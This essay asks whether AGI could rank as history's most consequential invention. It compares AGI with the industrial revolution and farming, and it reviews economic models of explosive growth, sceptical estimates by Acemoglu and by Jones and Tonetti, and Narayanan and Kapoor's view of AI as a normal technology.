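The units differ too much for the table to rank the seven, but it does show that long delays are normal for inventions that people have to build into farms, factories and trades. A government, by contrast, could use a nuclear weapon without anyone else changing how they worked. If AGI is more like steam than like the bomb, a disappointing first decade or two would be only weak evidence against its importance, since steam would also have looked disappointing in 1830. A slow start wouldn't be evidence for its importance either, because a minor invention would start the same way.

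### Why the industrial revolution stands out

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examines how much human wellbeing changed between 1000 BCE and 2000. He tracks six measures: life expectancy, income per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, military power as a stand-in for technology, and the share of people living in democracies. All six barely change for most of that time. Soon after 1800, extreme poverty begins to fall sharply and the other five measures begin to rise sharply.

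Before industrialization, average life expectancy ranged from about 25 to 30 years. By 2000 it was about 36 years above the top of that range, an increase seven times as large as the range itself. World income per person stayed between $90 and $200 in 1990 prices until 1800, then reached $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000.

The growth rate of income itself increased, so the chart's shape isn't just the result of steady percentage growth, which can also look flat and then steep on an ordinary chart. If income had risen at a constant rate from $90 in 1000 BCE to $200 in 1800, it would have grown by about 0.03% a year. In the twentieth century it grew by about 2.3% a year.

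Famous events hardly show on the same charts. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed nearly 10% of the world's population, but the curves soon returned to where they had been. He also notes that a complete cure for cancer would add only 2.83 years to American life expectancy, so it would take about a dozen advances of that size to match the rise since 1800. He thinks AI able to automate most human labour would very probably have a much bigger effect than the cure, though he has no estimate of how much bigger.

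Some of the flatness comes from gaps in the data. Nobody measured life expectancy or poverty worldwide in 500 BCE, so Muehlhauser drew gently rising lines to represent what historians believe. His source for democracy starts in 1800, and he entered zero for every earlier year. The energy and military figures cover only the most advanced regions of East and West. He found no long-run data on happiness or social lives, and gave up on measuring slavery, which might have followed a very different path. He also admits that his working assumption, that the industrial revolution caused the change, is "quite plausibly wrong". Still, the rise since 1800 is so large that fairly large errors in the ancient figures wouldn't hide it.

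A more serious problem is that five of the six measures are averages or shares, so they would not change if an invention let twice as many people live equally well. *Culture and the Great Escape*, a paper on the origins of the industrial revolution, says that before industry, higher productivity usually led to a larger population with the same standard of living.

This affects farming most. Muehlhauser calls it perhaps the best rival to the industrial revolution but mostly leaves it out, because it began before written records and the evidence about wellbeing is thin. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, guesses on his blog Cold Takes that farming made life noticeably worse, partly by subjecting more people to rigid hierarchy and slavery. The industrial revolution therefore clearly ranks first by how well the average person lives, but farming has a much stronger case if the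 standard is how many people there are.

### Do the revolutions form a pattern?

Some economists see farming and industry as parts of a longer acceleration. In 1993, Kremer explained it as a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food and goods, and more food supports more people. Each round starts with more inventors than the last.

David Roodman, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, expresses the pattern as *g* = *s* × *y*^*B*, where *g* is the growth rate, *y* is the size of the economy or population, and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, the growth rate is constant. If *B* is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate, which is what Kremer found for population. Roodman estimates that *B* is about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE. Each doubling of output would then take about 32% less time than the one before, and under the formula the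 economy would become infinite after a little more than three times the length of the first doubling.

No economy can be infinite, and one forecast of this kind recently failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of population figures. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, when about 8.3 billion people were alive. The loop had broken soon after the forecast, because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer.

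In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) credits Robin Hanson as the first to study output rather than population over such a long period. Hanson saw separate jumps instead of one smooth curve. He estimated that the economy doubled roughly every 220,000 years when people lived by foraging and about every 900 years once they farmed. An article quoted in Afflictor's *Are We Nearing A Dramatic Moment In Economic History?* calls his figures "educated guesses" and says the economy has doubled about every 15 years since the Second World War.

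Farming made growth about 240 times faster, and industry made it about 60 times faster again. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own calculation gave days or weeks.

This shows only that such jumps have happened before, and two is a very small sample. Taken literally, the method also leads to implausible conclusions. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman points out that if the economy doubled in days in the next era, the era after that could begin within days, with the economy doubling in seconds.

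The industrial revolution counts mildly against a smooth growth curve. When Roodman fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance of world output being as high as it was in 1820. However, AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) found the industrial revolution almost exactly on trend, in what it calls a very crude analysis.

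### Garfinkel's objection

Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), doubts that anyone can find such a law in the evidence, mainly because the data are poor. Ancient China and Rome held censuses, but for most places and most of the last 10,000 years the population figures are guesses, and the output figures are guesses based on them. These figures can't show whether growth was speeding up in the centuries before the Industrial Revolution. The separate studies don't provide much independent support either, since Hanson and Muehlhauser both took their early income figures from the economist Brad DeLong.

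Garfinkel also doubts that one equation with a few fixed numbers can summarize something as varied as human history. Growth might have held steady at a different rate in each of the foraging, farming and industrial eras, or each era might have begun with a burst of growth that later faded. He thinks it more likely than either that growth before industry was irregular and stayed below some rough ceiling.

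Roodman is open to the idea that growth came in episodes, and concedes that the data are so bad that "fancy math" may not improve on ordinary argument. But he thinks Garfinkel has mostly refuted the claim that *B* is exactly 1. Any value above 0 still means growth that feeds on itself. He also complains that people on both sides say a curve fits "better" without stating how large or how random the errors should be, even though any curve fits if the errors can be anything.

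Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* judges that the past data fit accelerating growth reasonably well, but ambiguously. That seems right, because we can tell that growth has sped up without relying on the early figures. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. If the population had doubled every thousand years, it would have doubled 300 times, and there would be far more people than atoms in the Earth. Growth must have been almost zero for most of that time, and it clearly isn't now. We can't tell from the evidence whether it rose smoothly or in a few jumps.

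Either way, the series can't show that AI will cause the next acceleration. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043, but the model contains no information about AI. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, presents such forecasts as a challenge to the ordinary expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Connecting these forecasts to AGI requires a separate argument that machines could supply the ideas that extra people used to supply.

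### After life and language

A bolder comparison sets economics aside and likens AI to the origin of life. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (Qi, 2026), an opinion paper by a Stanford physicist, identifies three great changes in how the Earth's most complex information is stored and processed. The first was life, because DNA let useful traits outlast the creatures that had them. The second was language, which let people pass on what they knew without waiting for evolution. The third is AI, because for the first time something other than a human brain can interpret complex, open-ended information. On this view, printing and the internet were lesser changes because they moved information but left people to interpret it.

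If Qi is right, AI easily outranks every other invention, because life and language weren't inventions. But his three changes differ in kind: DNA stores information, language transmits it, and AI processes it. If the list is meant to cover new ways of processing information, it should include the first brains, which appeared more than 500 million years ago. There is a good case for including writing as a new way of storing information, since it let knowledge survive the death of everyone who had it. Qi counts writing as part of language, and his total of three depends on choices like this.

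The comparison is also a poor guide to how quickly such a change would take effect. People had language for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, and the population grew extremely slowly during that time. A change of this kind could matter enormously and still do little for anyone alive when it began.

Qi's best argument is about unwritten know-how, which Frey expects machines to have trouble acquiring. If models can learn it, their owners can copy it at almost no cost. Books never allowed this, which would help explain why AGI might outrank printing. But Qi says that models can learn such know-how "at least in part", and that the usual training data lack failed trials, half-finished steps and the behaviour of instruments. He wants AI to work inside laboratories to learn these things. His claim is therefore partly a forecast, and he offers no measurement of how much know-how models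 have already learned.

Makrehchi (2025) takes a calmer view in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*. He reviews seven upheavals, including writing, the Black Death and nuclear weapons, and finds that societies eventually adapted to each one with new norms and institutions. He expects AI to be manageable in most respects too, but sees a small chance of something far more extreme. The record is a little less reassuring than it looks, because societies destroyed by an upheaval could not record what happened to them. For example, diseases spread by the Columbian Exchange killed many of the peoples of the Americas before they could adapt.

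### Edgerton's criticism

In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton argues that histories of technology focus on when things were new and neglect when people used them. He thinks most rankings of inventions make the same mistake. The German army of the Second World War is famous for its tanks and rockets, but it invaded the Soviet Union with more than half a million horses. More people, many of them slave labourers, died building its V-2 rockets than were killed by them. Edgerton gives more attention to bicycles, sewing machines and corrugated iron, which changed life for huge numbers of poor people but rarely appear on lists of great inventions.

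He also insists on comparing a technology with the next best alternative instead of with nothing. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel did this for American railways, which people had assumed were indispensable because everyone used them. He worked out what it would have cost to send the same goods by canal, river and wagon in 1890, and found that railways had saved only a few per cent of national income.

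Edgerton thinks historians also overlook maintenance. Societies put a lot of effort into keeping old machines, roads and buildings working, and an invention that nobody can repair soon stops mattering.

The evidence on steam supports Edgerton. Watt's engine was most useful long after its fame had peaked, and the waterwheel remained a serious rival for sixty years. His criticism applies less to fertiliser, because the alternatives were much worse. By his standard, the estimated importance of a technology can still be very large if it is hard to replace.

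This standard sets a higher bar for AGI than enthusiasts usually do. The alternative to AGI is not a world without science or software but one of human experts with narrower AI, a combination that will probably keep improving. It is also too early to rank AGI by this standard, since nobody has used one for long. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of AGI's rank, but it doesn't suggest that the rank will be low.

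### One invention or many?

Muehlhauser's comparison sets a very high bar because "the industrial revolution" is a collection of events rather than a single invention. He asks in passing which events the name refers to. It usually covers spinning machines, coal, iron, steam and factories, and in his charts he also credits it with vaccines, sewers, electricity and fertiliser. Crawford (2022) complains that accounts of the period focus too narrowly on steam and coal, which were part of broader trends that began earlier and lasted longer.

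No single part of the Industrial Revolution could have produced it alone. As Muehlhauser notes, Heron of Alexandria built a working steam engine in antiquity, and another ancient inventor built a mechanical computer, but neither started an industrial revolution. The other parts mattered greatly, since steam made British workers only about 23% more productive over 150 years, whereas world income per person in 2000 was about 33 times its highest level before 1800.

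It is unfair to demand that AGI beat the whole of industrialisation if the wheel and the printing press only have to beat other single inventions. The bar set by single inventions is surprisingly low, at least in the economic figures, since an AGI that raised output per worker by a quarter would match steam.

But if defenders of AGI credit it with the drugs, robots and power stations it would help to design, they are describing what is also a bundle of inventions, and the right comparison is with industrialisation as a whole.

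On some measures AGI couldn't match industrialisation because there is too little room left for improvement. For example, most of the world has already escaped extreme poverty, so AGI couldn't lift as large a share of people out of it. Income has no such limit, and another 33-fold rise from its 2000 level would bring the world average to about $214,000 a person in 1990 prices. At the twentieth century's growth rate, that would take about 150 years without AGI.

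## Could AGI change the rate of economic growth?

At 30% annual growth, another 33-fold rise in income would take 13 years instead of 150. Some economists think AGI could make growth that fast, which is why they expect it to be a break in history rather than another useful technology. Others start from very similar equations but expect AI to make little difference to growth for decades.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, sets the threshold for "explosive" growth at 30% a year. This is growth in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

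### Why population sets the pace

An economy produces things with labour, capital (machines, buildings and computers) and technology. It can spend some of each year's output on more capital or on research, but it can't build more workers. Without more workers, extra machines soon become less useful. For example, a second lathe adds little if one machinist has to run both.

Higher output once led to more workers, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. Kremer described this loop, and Davidson argues that falling birth rates broke it, which would explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years.

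An AGI that could do a worker's job would restore the loop, because a company can buy more computers with its profits. It could also do research, so the number of people would no longer limit the supply of ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that this is why AI might speed up growth when electricity, cars and computers did not. Labour is the most important input to production, and the only major one that an economy can't increase by reinvesting its output. A working fusion reactor would make energy cheaper, but people would still have to run the factories.

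Suppose machines can do all the work and an economy doubles its stock of them. Output roughly doubles, because a second set of factories can do whatever the first set does. If the economy also doubles its research, new ideas raise output further. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the United States which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about a quarter, even allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Output then reaches about two and a half times its original level, so the next doubling of machines and research takes less time than the last. By their formula, growth would still keep accelerating if doubling the machines alone raised output by only a little more than 60%.

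### Two kinds of explosion

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out when this could happen and distinguished two cases. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date. Like the earlier curves that reach infinity, a Type II curve could hold only for a while.

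If machines do all the work of producing goods, while technology improves at its usual pace, the result is Type I. Output is then the capital stock multiplied by its productivity, *A*, and the growth rate is

*g* + *s* × *A* − *d*

where *g* is the growth rate of *A*, *s* is the share of output that people invest, and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. Take *A* as 0.4, meaning that $100 of capital produces $40 of output a year, and let people invest 20% of output while 5% of capital wears out. If technology improves by 2% a year, the economy grows by 5% a year at first, 13% after 35 years and 29% after 70. Even complete automation of production could therefore take a lifetime to reach Davidson's threshold if it didn't also speed up research.

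If machines do all the research, the result can be Type II. While people still produce the goods, this requires past ideas to make new ones easier to find. Aghion and colleagues doubt that past ideas have this effect on average, because researchers may have found the easy ideas first. AI might be a better fisherman, they write, but "it would not change what is in the pond". If machines also produce the goods, this condition matters less, because growing output can fund more and more machines for research.

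Automation might not have to be complete. In one example, machines do half the tasks in production and half the tasks in research, and output still becomes infinite if new ideas raise productivity enough. (Charles Jones has since marked a step in the published proof as wrong and pointed readers to a correct proof by the economist Phil Trammell.) But the example assumes that an economy can fairly easily make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another.

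Aghion and colleagues think it is more natural to assume the opposite, that tasks depend on one another. A hospital with unlimited free diagnosis still couldn't care for its patients without nurses. If tasks are linked in this way, growth explodes only when machines can do all of them. The economist William Baumol described a related effect in 1967, now called cost disease. Industries that become much more productive, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy, while spending shifts towards work that is hard to speed up. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, but growth hasn't accelerated.

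For the same reason, a superintelligence would not necessarily cause an economic explosion. It might improve itself very quickly at every intellectual task and still depend on power stations, and thermodynamics limits how efficient those can be. The outcome would depend on whether its ideas could also make physical work much more productive.

### The bottleneck, worked through

Let *s* now be the share of tasks that machines do, *A* the productivity of those tasks, and *B* the productivity of the rest. Both *A* and *B* start at 1. Suppose that output is

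1 / (*s*/*A* + (1 − *s*)/*B*)

This is a kind of average in which the lowest values count most. Output starts at 1, and the table shows how far it rises when AI improves the automated tasks and nothing else changes.

| Share of tasks automated | *A* = 10 | *A* = 100 | *A* unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

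If machines do half the tasks, making them a hundred times more productive gives nearly all the benefit of making them infinitely productive. After that, automating more tasks raises output far more than improving the machines does. Raising the share of automated tasks from 90% to 99% multiplies the maximum possible output by ten, the same gain as going from zero to 90%.

Suppose that AI automates 90% of tasks and never manages the others. Output rises tenfold, but only once. If the rise takes 20 years, growth averages 12% a year, and if it takes a century, growth averages 2.3%, the same as in the twentieth century. After that, output can grow only as fast as *B*. People would be ten times richer, but their incomes might then grow by 1% a year, or not at all. Economists call the tenfold rise a level effect and a lasting change in the rate a growth effect.

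*B* need not stay at 1, though. If the people who used to do the automated 90% of tasks move to the remaining 10%, each remaining task gets ten times as many workers. *B* then rises to 10 and output rises a hundredfold, the figure Erdil and Besiroglu give for this case. They assume that labour moves freely between tasks, so a redundant accountant would have to be as good at nursing as a nurse. If AI also found ways to make workers in the remaining tasks more productive each year, *B* would keep rising, and growth would continue at the rate *B* improved.

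If *s* reaches 1, *B* drops out of the formula and output equals *A*. Any improvement in the machines then raises output by the same proportion, and some of the extra output can pay for better machines, which raise output again.

Growth also depends on the pace of automation. Suppose machines are infinitely productive at whatever they can do, and each year they take over another 1% of the original tasks. Output grows by 1% in the first year, 2% in the fifty-first and 11% in the ninety-first, and it doubles in the ninety-ninth. Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to argue that slow growth in the early decades wouldn't rule out an explosion later. But suppose machines instead take over 2% of the tasks that people *still do* each year. Growth then stays at about 2% a year, even as people have less and less left to do. Aghion and colleagues produce steady growth in much the same way, which might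 help explain why the growth rate has been so stable through two centuries of automation.

All these figures depend on how easily one task can replace another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 in the formula above. If workers didn't change tasks, unlimited automation of 95% of tasks would raise output twentyfold at an elasticity of 0.5, but only 3.6-fold at 0.3. At 1 or more, output would have no ceiling.

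### Even odds

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and a best guess at how much computing a human brain does. At that price, investing about a fifth of world output could add AI workers fast enough to push economic growth above 30% a year without any new technology. Many countries already invest that share of their own output.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the brain does ten times as much computing as assumed, which is within the range of serious estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produced. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, which would make up for that difference in a little over eight years. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots' bodies, and an industrial robot for a job like spot welding cost around $100,000.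 Finally, it assumes that enough chips exist, but in 2023 all the world's computing hardware could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force.

"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" considers nine objections and rates each "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth by itself. Governments might restrict AI, as England once tried to stop its industrial machinery from being exported and its skilled workers from emigrating. People smuggled out the machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament gave up by the 1840s. Land and energy will eventually run short, but towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land, and the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use.

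A better objection is that automation might take a long time. If full automation multiplied world output by 10,000 but took 80 years, growth would average 12% a year and never have to reach 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 or 40 years is about the slowest plausible transition. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will be too unreliable to work without supervision. If people still had to do a quarter of all tasks, and those tasks were hard to replace, output might rise only eightfold. Growth would still average 30% a year if that rise happened within eight years.

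Several obstacles could together prevent explosive growth even if each is unlikely to do so alone. With five independent obstacles, each with a one-in-eight chance of stopping it, the chance of explosive growth would be only about even. Erdil and Besiroglu think the obstacles are related, so an AI that could get round one could probably get round others. This makes the obstacles less likely to prevent explosive growth than if they were independent. They conclude that if AI becomes able to do nearly all work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and that any estimate below 20% would be unreasonably low. They report that Davidson put the chance at 30% for the same century, also assuming that sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

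Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn assume in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) that growth rates would rise "plausibly by several orders of magnitude" if cheap machines replaced almost all labour, including research. Two orders of magnitude would turn 3% a year into 300%. Their paper is about how governments should prepare for such a world, and they say they don't argue for this assumption.

The case for explosive growth is strongest when it assumes that machines can do everything people do at a lower cost. Under that assumption, most growth models predict a large acceleration. But economists built those models to explain growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested them against growth of 30%.

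### The sceptics' estimates

The best-known low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper estimates that AI can affect about 20% of the work in the American economy, and that within ten years firms will find it worthwhile to automate about 23% of that, or a little under 5% of all work. Multiplying that share by a cost saving of about 14% on those tasks gives an increase in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) of about 0.66% over the ten years.

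*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts Acemoglu's estimate at less than 0.1 percentage points a year. It also cites a reply by Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got 0.7 points a year, around ten times as much. The method multiplies uncertain numbers, so its results are sensitive to them. If firms automated all of the affected work and halved its cost, the same calculation would give 10% over the decade.

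Acemoglu estimated the effect of AI tools like those of 2023, and he left out any transformation of science because he thought it unlikely to matter within ten years. His figure is therefore not an estimate for AGI. A low figure for the first decade is also weak evidence about later decades, since steam power started slowly too.

William Nordhaus of Yale, another Nobel laureate, looked for signs of an approaching economic singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015. He reasoned that growth could explode only if computing became a good substitute for other things. In that case, people should spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, productivity growth should speed up, and a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital instead of to workers. Most of his tests came out negative. Capital's share of income was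 rising, but so slowly that the singularity would still have been about a century away.

The indicators Nordhaus tested are worth watching because they would help distinguish AGI's effects from a long boom in chip sales. But his data covered computers in general, before modern AI. The case for explosive growth depends on machines that can do jobs such as a plumber's, which those computers couldn't do however cheap they became. His tests showed that explosive growth hadn't started, but they didn't rule out its starting later.

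### Weak links

Charles Jones has done the most to explain why the acceleration might be slow. He and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, asked ChatGPT to list the main tasks in several American industries and estimate how much of each task machines did in various years, a method they call "heroic". For private business as a whole, it estimated that the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, but the machines already in use had kept improving, the United States would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth.

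They then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at everything a person can do from a computer, which they assume is a third of the economy. This AI would meet many definitions of AGI. With an elasticity of 0.3, total output rises by less than 20%, slightly less than steam eventually added to British output per worker. With an elasticity of 0.5, as in the worked example, output rises by 50%.

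These figures assume that nobody who loses an office job takes up other work, because Jones and Tonetti hold everything else constant. If the displaced workers doubled the labour available for all other work, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48%. The figures also exclude any new ideas the AI might produce, which are the main reason to expect AGI to be more consequential than steam power.

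Jones and Tonetti's full model includes ideas and lets automation speed up the research that produces them. If AI continues the pattern of the last 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. In a faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% in 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their work.

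In the slower version, if the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never gets there, growth eventually reaches 19% a year, though it takes far more than a century to get near that rate. The 19% depends on the population growing by 1% a year for ever. With a constant population, growth would eventually fall to zero, so the old limit returns as long as there is always some work that only people can do.

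The draft's numbers are provisional, and some have probably changed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives 13% as the growth rate in 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. This criticism is reasonable because both of the main versions base their pace on past industries, and neither covers the case where somebody builds a machine in 2035 that can do nearly every job. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes these bottlenecks.

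In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) doesn't rule out explosive growth. He finds it "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate if AI and robots can do every task a human can, but he expects the last few weak links, the tasks that still hold back output, to delay this. For example, people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive.

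| Estimate | What AI does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Tools like those of 2023 take over under 5% of work within ten years | Less than 0.1 points a year on productivity growth |
| Nordhaus | Computing gets cheaper, as it did before modern AI | Few signs of an approaching explosion |
| Jones and Tonetti, slower version | Automation continues at about its past pace | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
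| Jones and Tonetti, faster version | Machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry | Growth of nearly 10% a year in 2040 |
| Davidson | Sufficiently advanced AI arrives | 30% chance of explosive growth this century |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI can do nearly all work | About an even chance of explosive growth this century |

These estimates conflict less than their range suggests, because someone could accept both Acemoglu's figure for the AI of 2023 and Erdil and Besiroglu's odds for a machine that can do nearly everything. The disagreement is about how soon such a machine will exist and whether it will be able to do the last few per cent of the work. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people may keep doing for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Much of this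 work is physical, so a system could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI and still leave the economy with most of its bottlenecks.

### Does the historical claim need faster growth?

AGI could be the most consequential invention in history without causing explosive growth, though such growth would be strong evidence for the claim. If 90% automation raised output tenfold over a century, people would be ten times richer, but growth would average 2.3% a year, which would look like a continuation of twentieth-century growth. Whether AGI was responsible would depend on how fast the economy would have grown without it. It might have grown much more slowly, since birth rates are falling and new ideas seem to be getting harder to find.

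If Jones and Tonetti are even roughly right, automation has accounted for most of the growth in American productivity since 1950 without making growth any faster. That would mean a technology can be important even if it doesn't raise the growth rate.

Total growth can also hide very large changes. In the worked example, unlimited productivity in half of all tasks only doubles output. That could mean free and unlimited medical advice, legal help, teaching and software, while housing and nursing stayed as scarce as ever. Coey (2025), in *Beware arguments from cost disease*, argues that AI could radically transform large parts of the economy, and raise living standards correspondingly, even if overall growth is slow. He thinks people should focus more on how much more productive each sector will become and less on the total.

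Jones combines the two views in one essay. He calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, while Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes his arguments as strong reasons to expect a modest effect on growth in the medium term. The two views are compatible. Even so, his claim is smaller than Losey's, because "the modern era" excludes fire, farming and writing.

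Some consequences of AGI would hardly count as growth. Nuclear weapons, likewise, are on most lists of great inventions for reasons other than their effect on output. The working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), warns that weak links may make the risks arrive sooner even as they hold back the benefits, because damaging one link can be enough to break a chain. Someone could use AI to attack the financial system without first automating the rest of the economy.

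Faster growth wouldn't be sufficient either. Three years at 30% would make world output 2.2 times as large, about as much as eight years at the 10% that China sustained during its boom. If growth then returned to normal, AGI would have had a much smaller effect than industrialisation. To match the 33-fold rise in income since 1800, growth of 30% would have to last for 13 years, or growth of 10% for 37.

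Who got the output would also matter. An economy could grow explosively by building computers that design factories that build more computers, with little of the output reaching people. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AIs could own property and buy things for themselves, gross world product would include their purchases. Such an economy might be the most consequential thing that ever happened, but we couldn't tell from the growth rate alone whether anyone was better off.

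Growth figures may not settle the question for a long time. Jones and Tonetti ran their slower version with three different endings. In one, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes. In another, people always have to do 3% of the tasks and growth dies away. In the third, the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The three paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

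## Is AI spreading like an ordinary technology?

AGI's importance may not show up in growth figures for decades, but the spread of today's AI is already visible. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think it is spreading as electricity did and will continue to. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, is the best-known alternative to the view that AI will soon become superintelligent and change everything at once.

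### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in a sense that also covers electricity and the internet, so the word isn't meant to belittle it. They reject the idea that AI is something like a new species, which both hopeful and gloomy forecasters often assume.

Many readers took "normal" to mean dull or predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that powerful technologies often have effects that nobody foresees. The delusions that some chatbot users develop surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people expected has not materialised. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities advance rapidly, and they don't predict that it will stop improving.

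They think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as the industrial revolution automated most physical ones. Someone could therefore accept their whole framework and still rank AI with industrialisation, as long as the change took decades and depended on much besides the technology itself.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, argues that the label doesn't fit. In an interview, Narayanan described a foreseeable future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI systems, which doesn't sound like normal technology. He and Kapoor partly agree. They have written that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but it wouldn't have signalled what they were arguing against.

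The central claim of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" is that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it, and that many steps lie between the two. They call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology, and few people would deny it. But all those steps could still take only five years, so their forecast of decades needs a separate argument about how slow each step is.

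### From method to changed organisation

Narayanan also used the title *AI as Normal Technology* for his World Bank conference slides, which divide the chain into four steps. The examples in the table are his, and the obstacles come from his essays with Kapoor.

| Step | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | The cost of computing, and data that people can gather only in the real world |
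| Products | A code editor that uses AI | Making a model reliable enough for a particular job |
| Early adoption | Individuals who create simple apps with AI | The time people take to learn new habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and professions that have to change |

The second step is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compare chess with driving in a passage that the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. That took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely put many more cars on the road at each stage.

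The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behavior, such as whether they will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most relied on statistical methods that are decades old.

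Adoption can be slow even when a product is one click away. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Adapting to new technology can take even longer. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious.

The guide adds that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast. In law and science, faster work may also just intensify competition. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents, they may do so without making the verdict any better or cheaper.

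These examples make slow change believable in hospitals, courts and aviation, but those are among the most cautious fields. The forecast that change will take decades across the whole economy rests mainly on the history of electricity, computers and the internet. AI differs from all three because a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but think it has made the whole process only slightly faster and mostly makes adoption *feel* faster, because people now have to decide whether to use each new feature as soon as they hear of it.

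### AGI and the atomic bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, apply the same reasoning to AGI. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a milestone because nobody could doubt that it worked once it had exploded, and because it changed world politics almost immediately. They expect neither to be true of AGI. They think businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans if a company announced that it had built AGI.

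Their argument depends on what a definition of AGI measures. Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI must outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Whether a system does so depends partly on conditions outside it, such as the tools it can use and the decisions people let it make. A laboratory test can't settle the matter, so people could recognise an AGI only in retrospect. Definitions based on exams have the opposite fault, because developers can train a system to pass the exam without making it useful.

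They give medical research as one example, arguing that an AI can't do a medical researcher's job, however capable it is, because societies will not let it run large experiments on people. The example is weaker than they suggest, because human researchers can't experiment on people as they please either. Researchers propose a trial, an ethics committee approves it, and nurses and doctors carry it out. An AI could design trials under the same rules.

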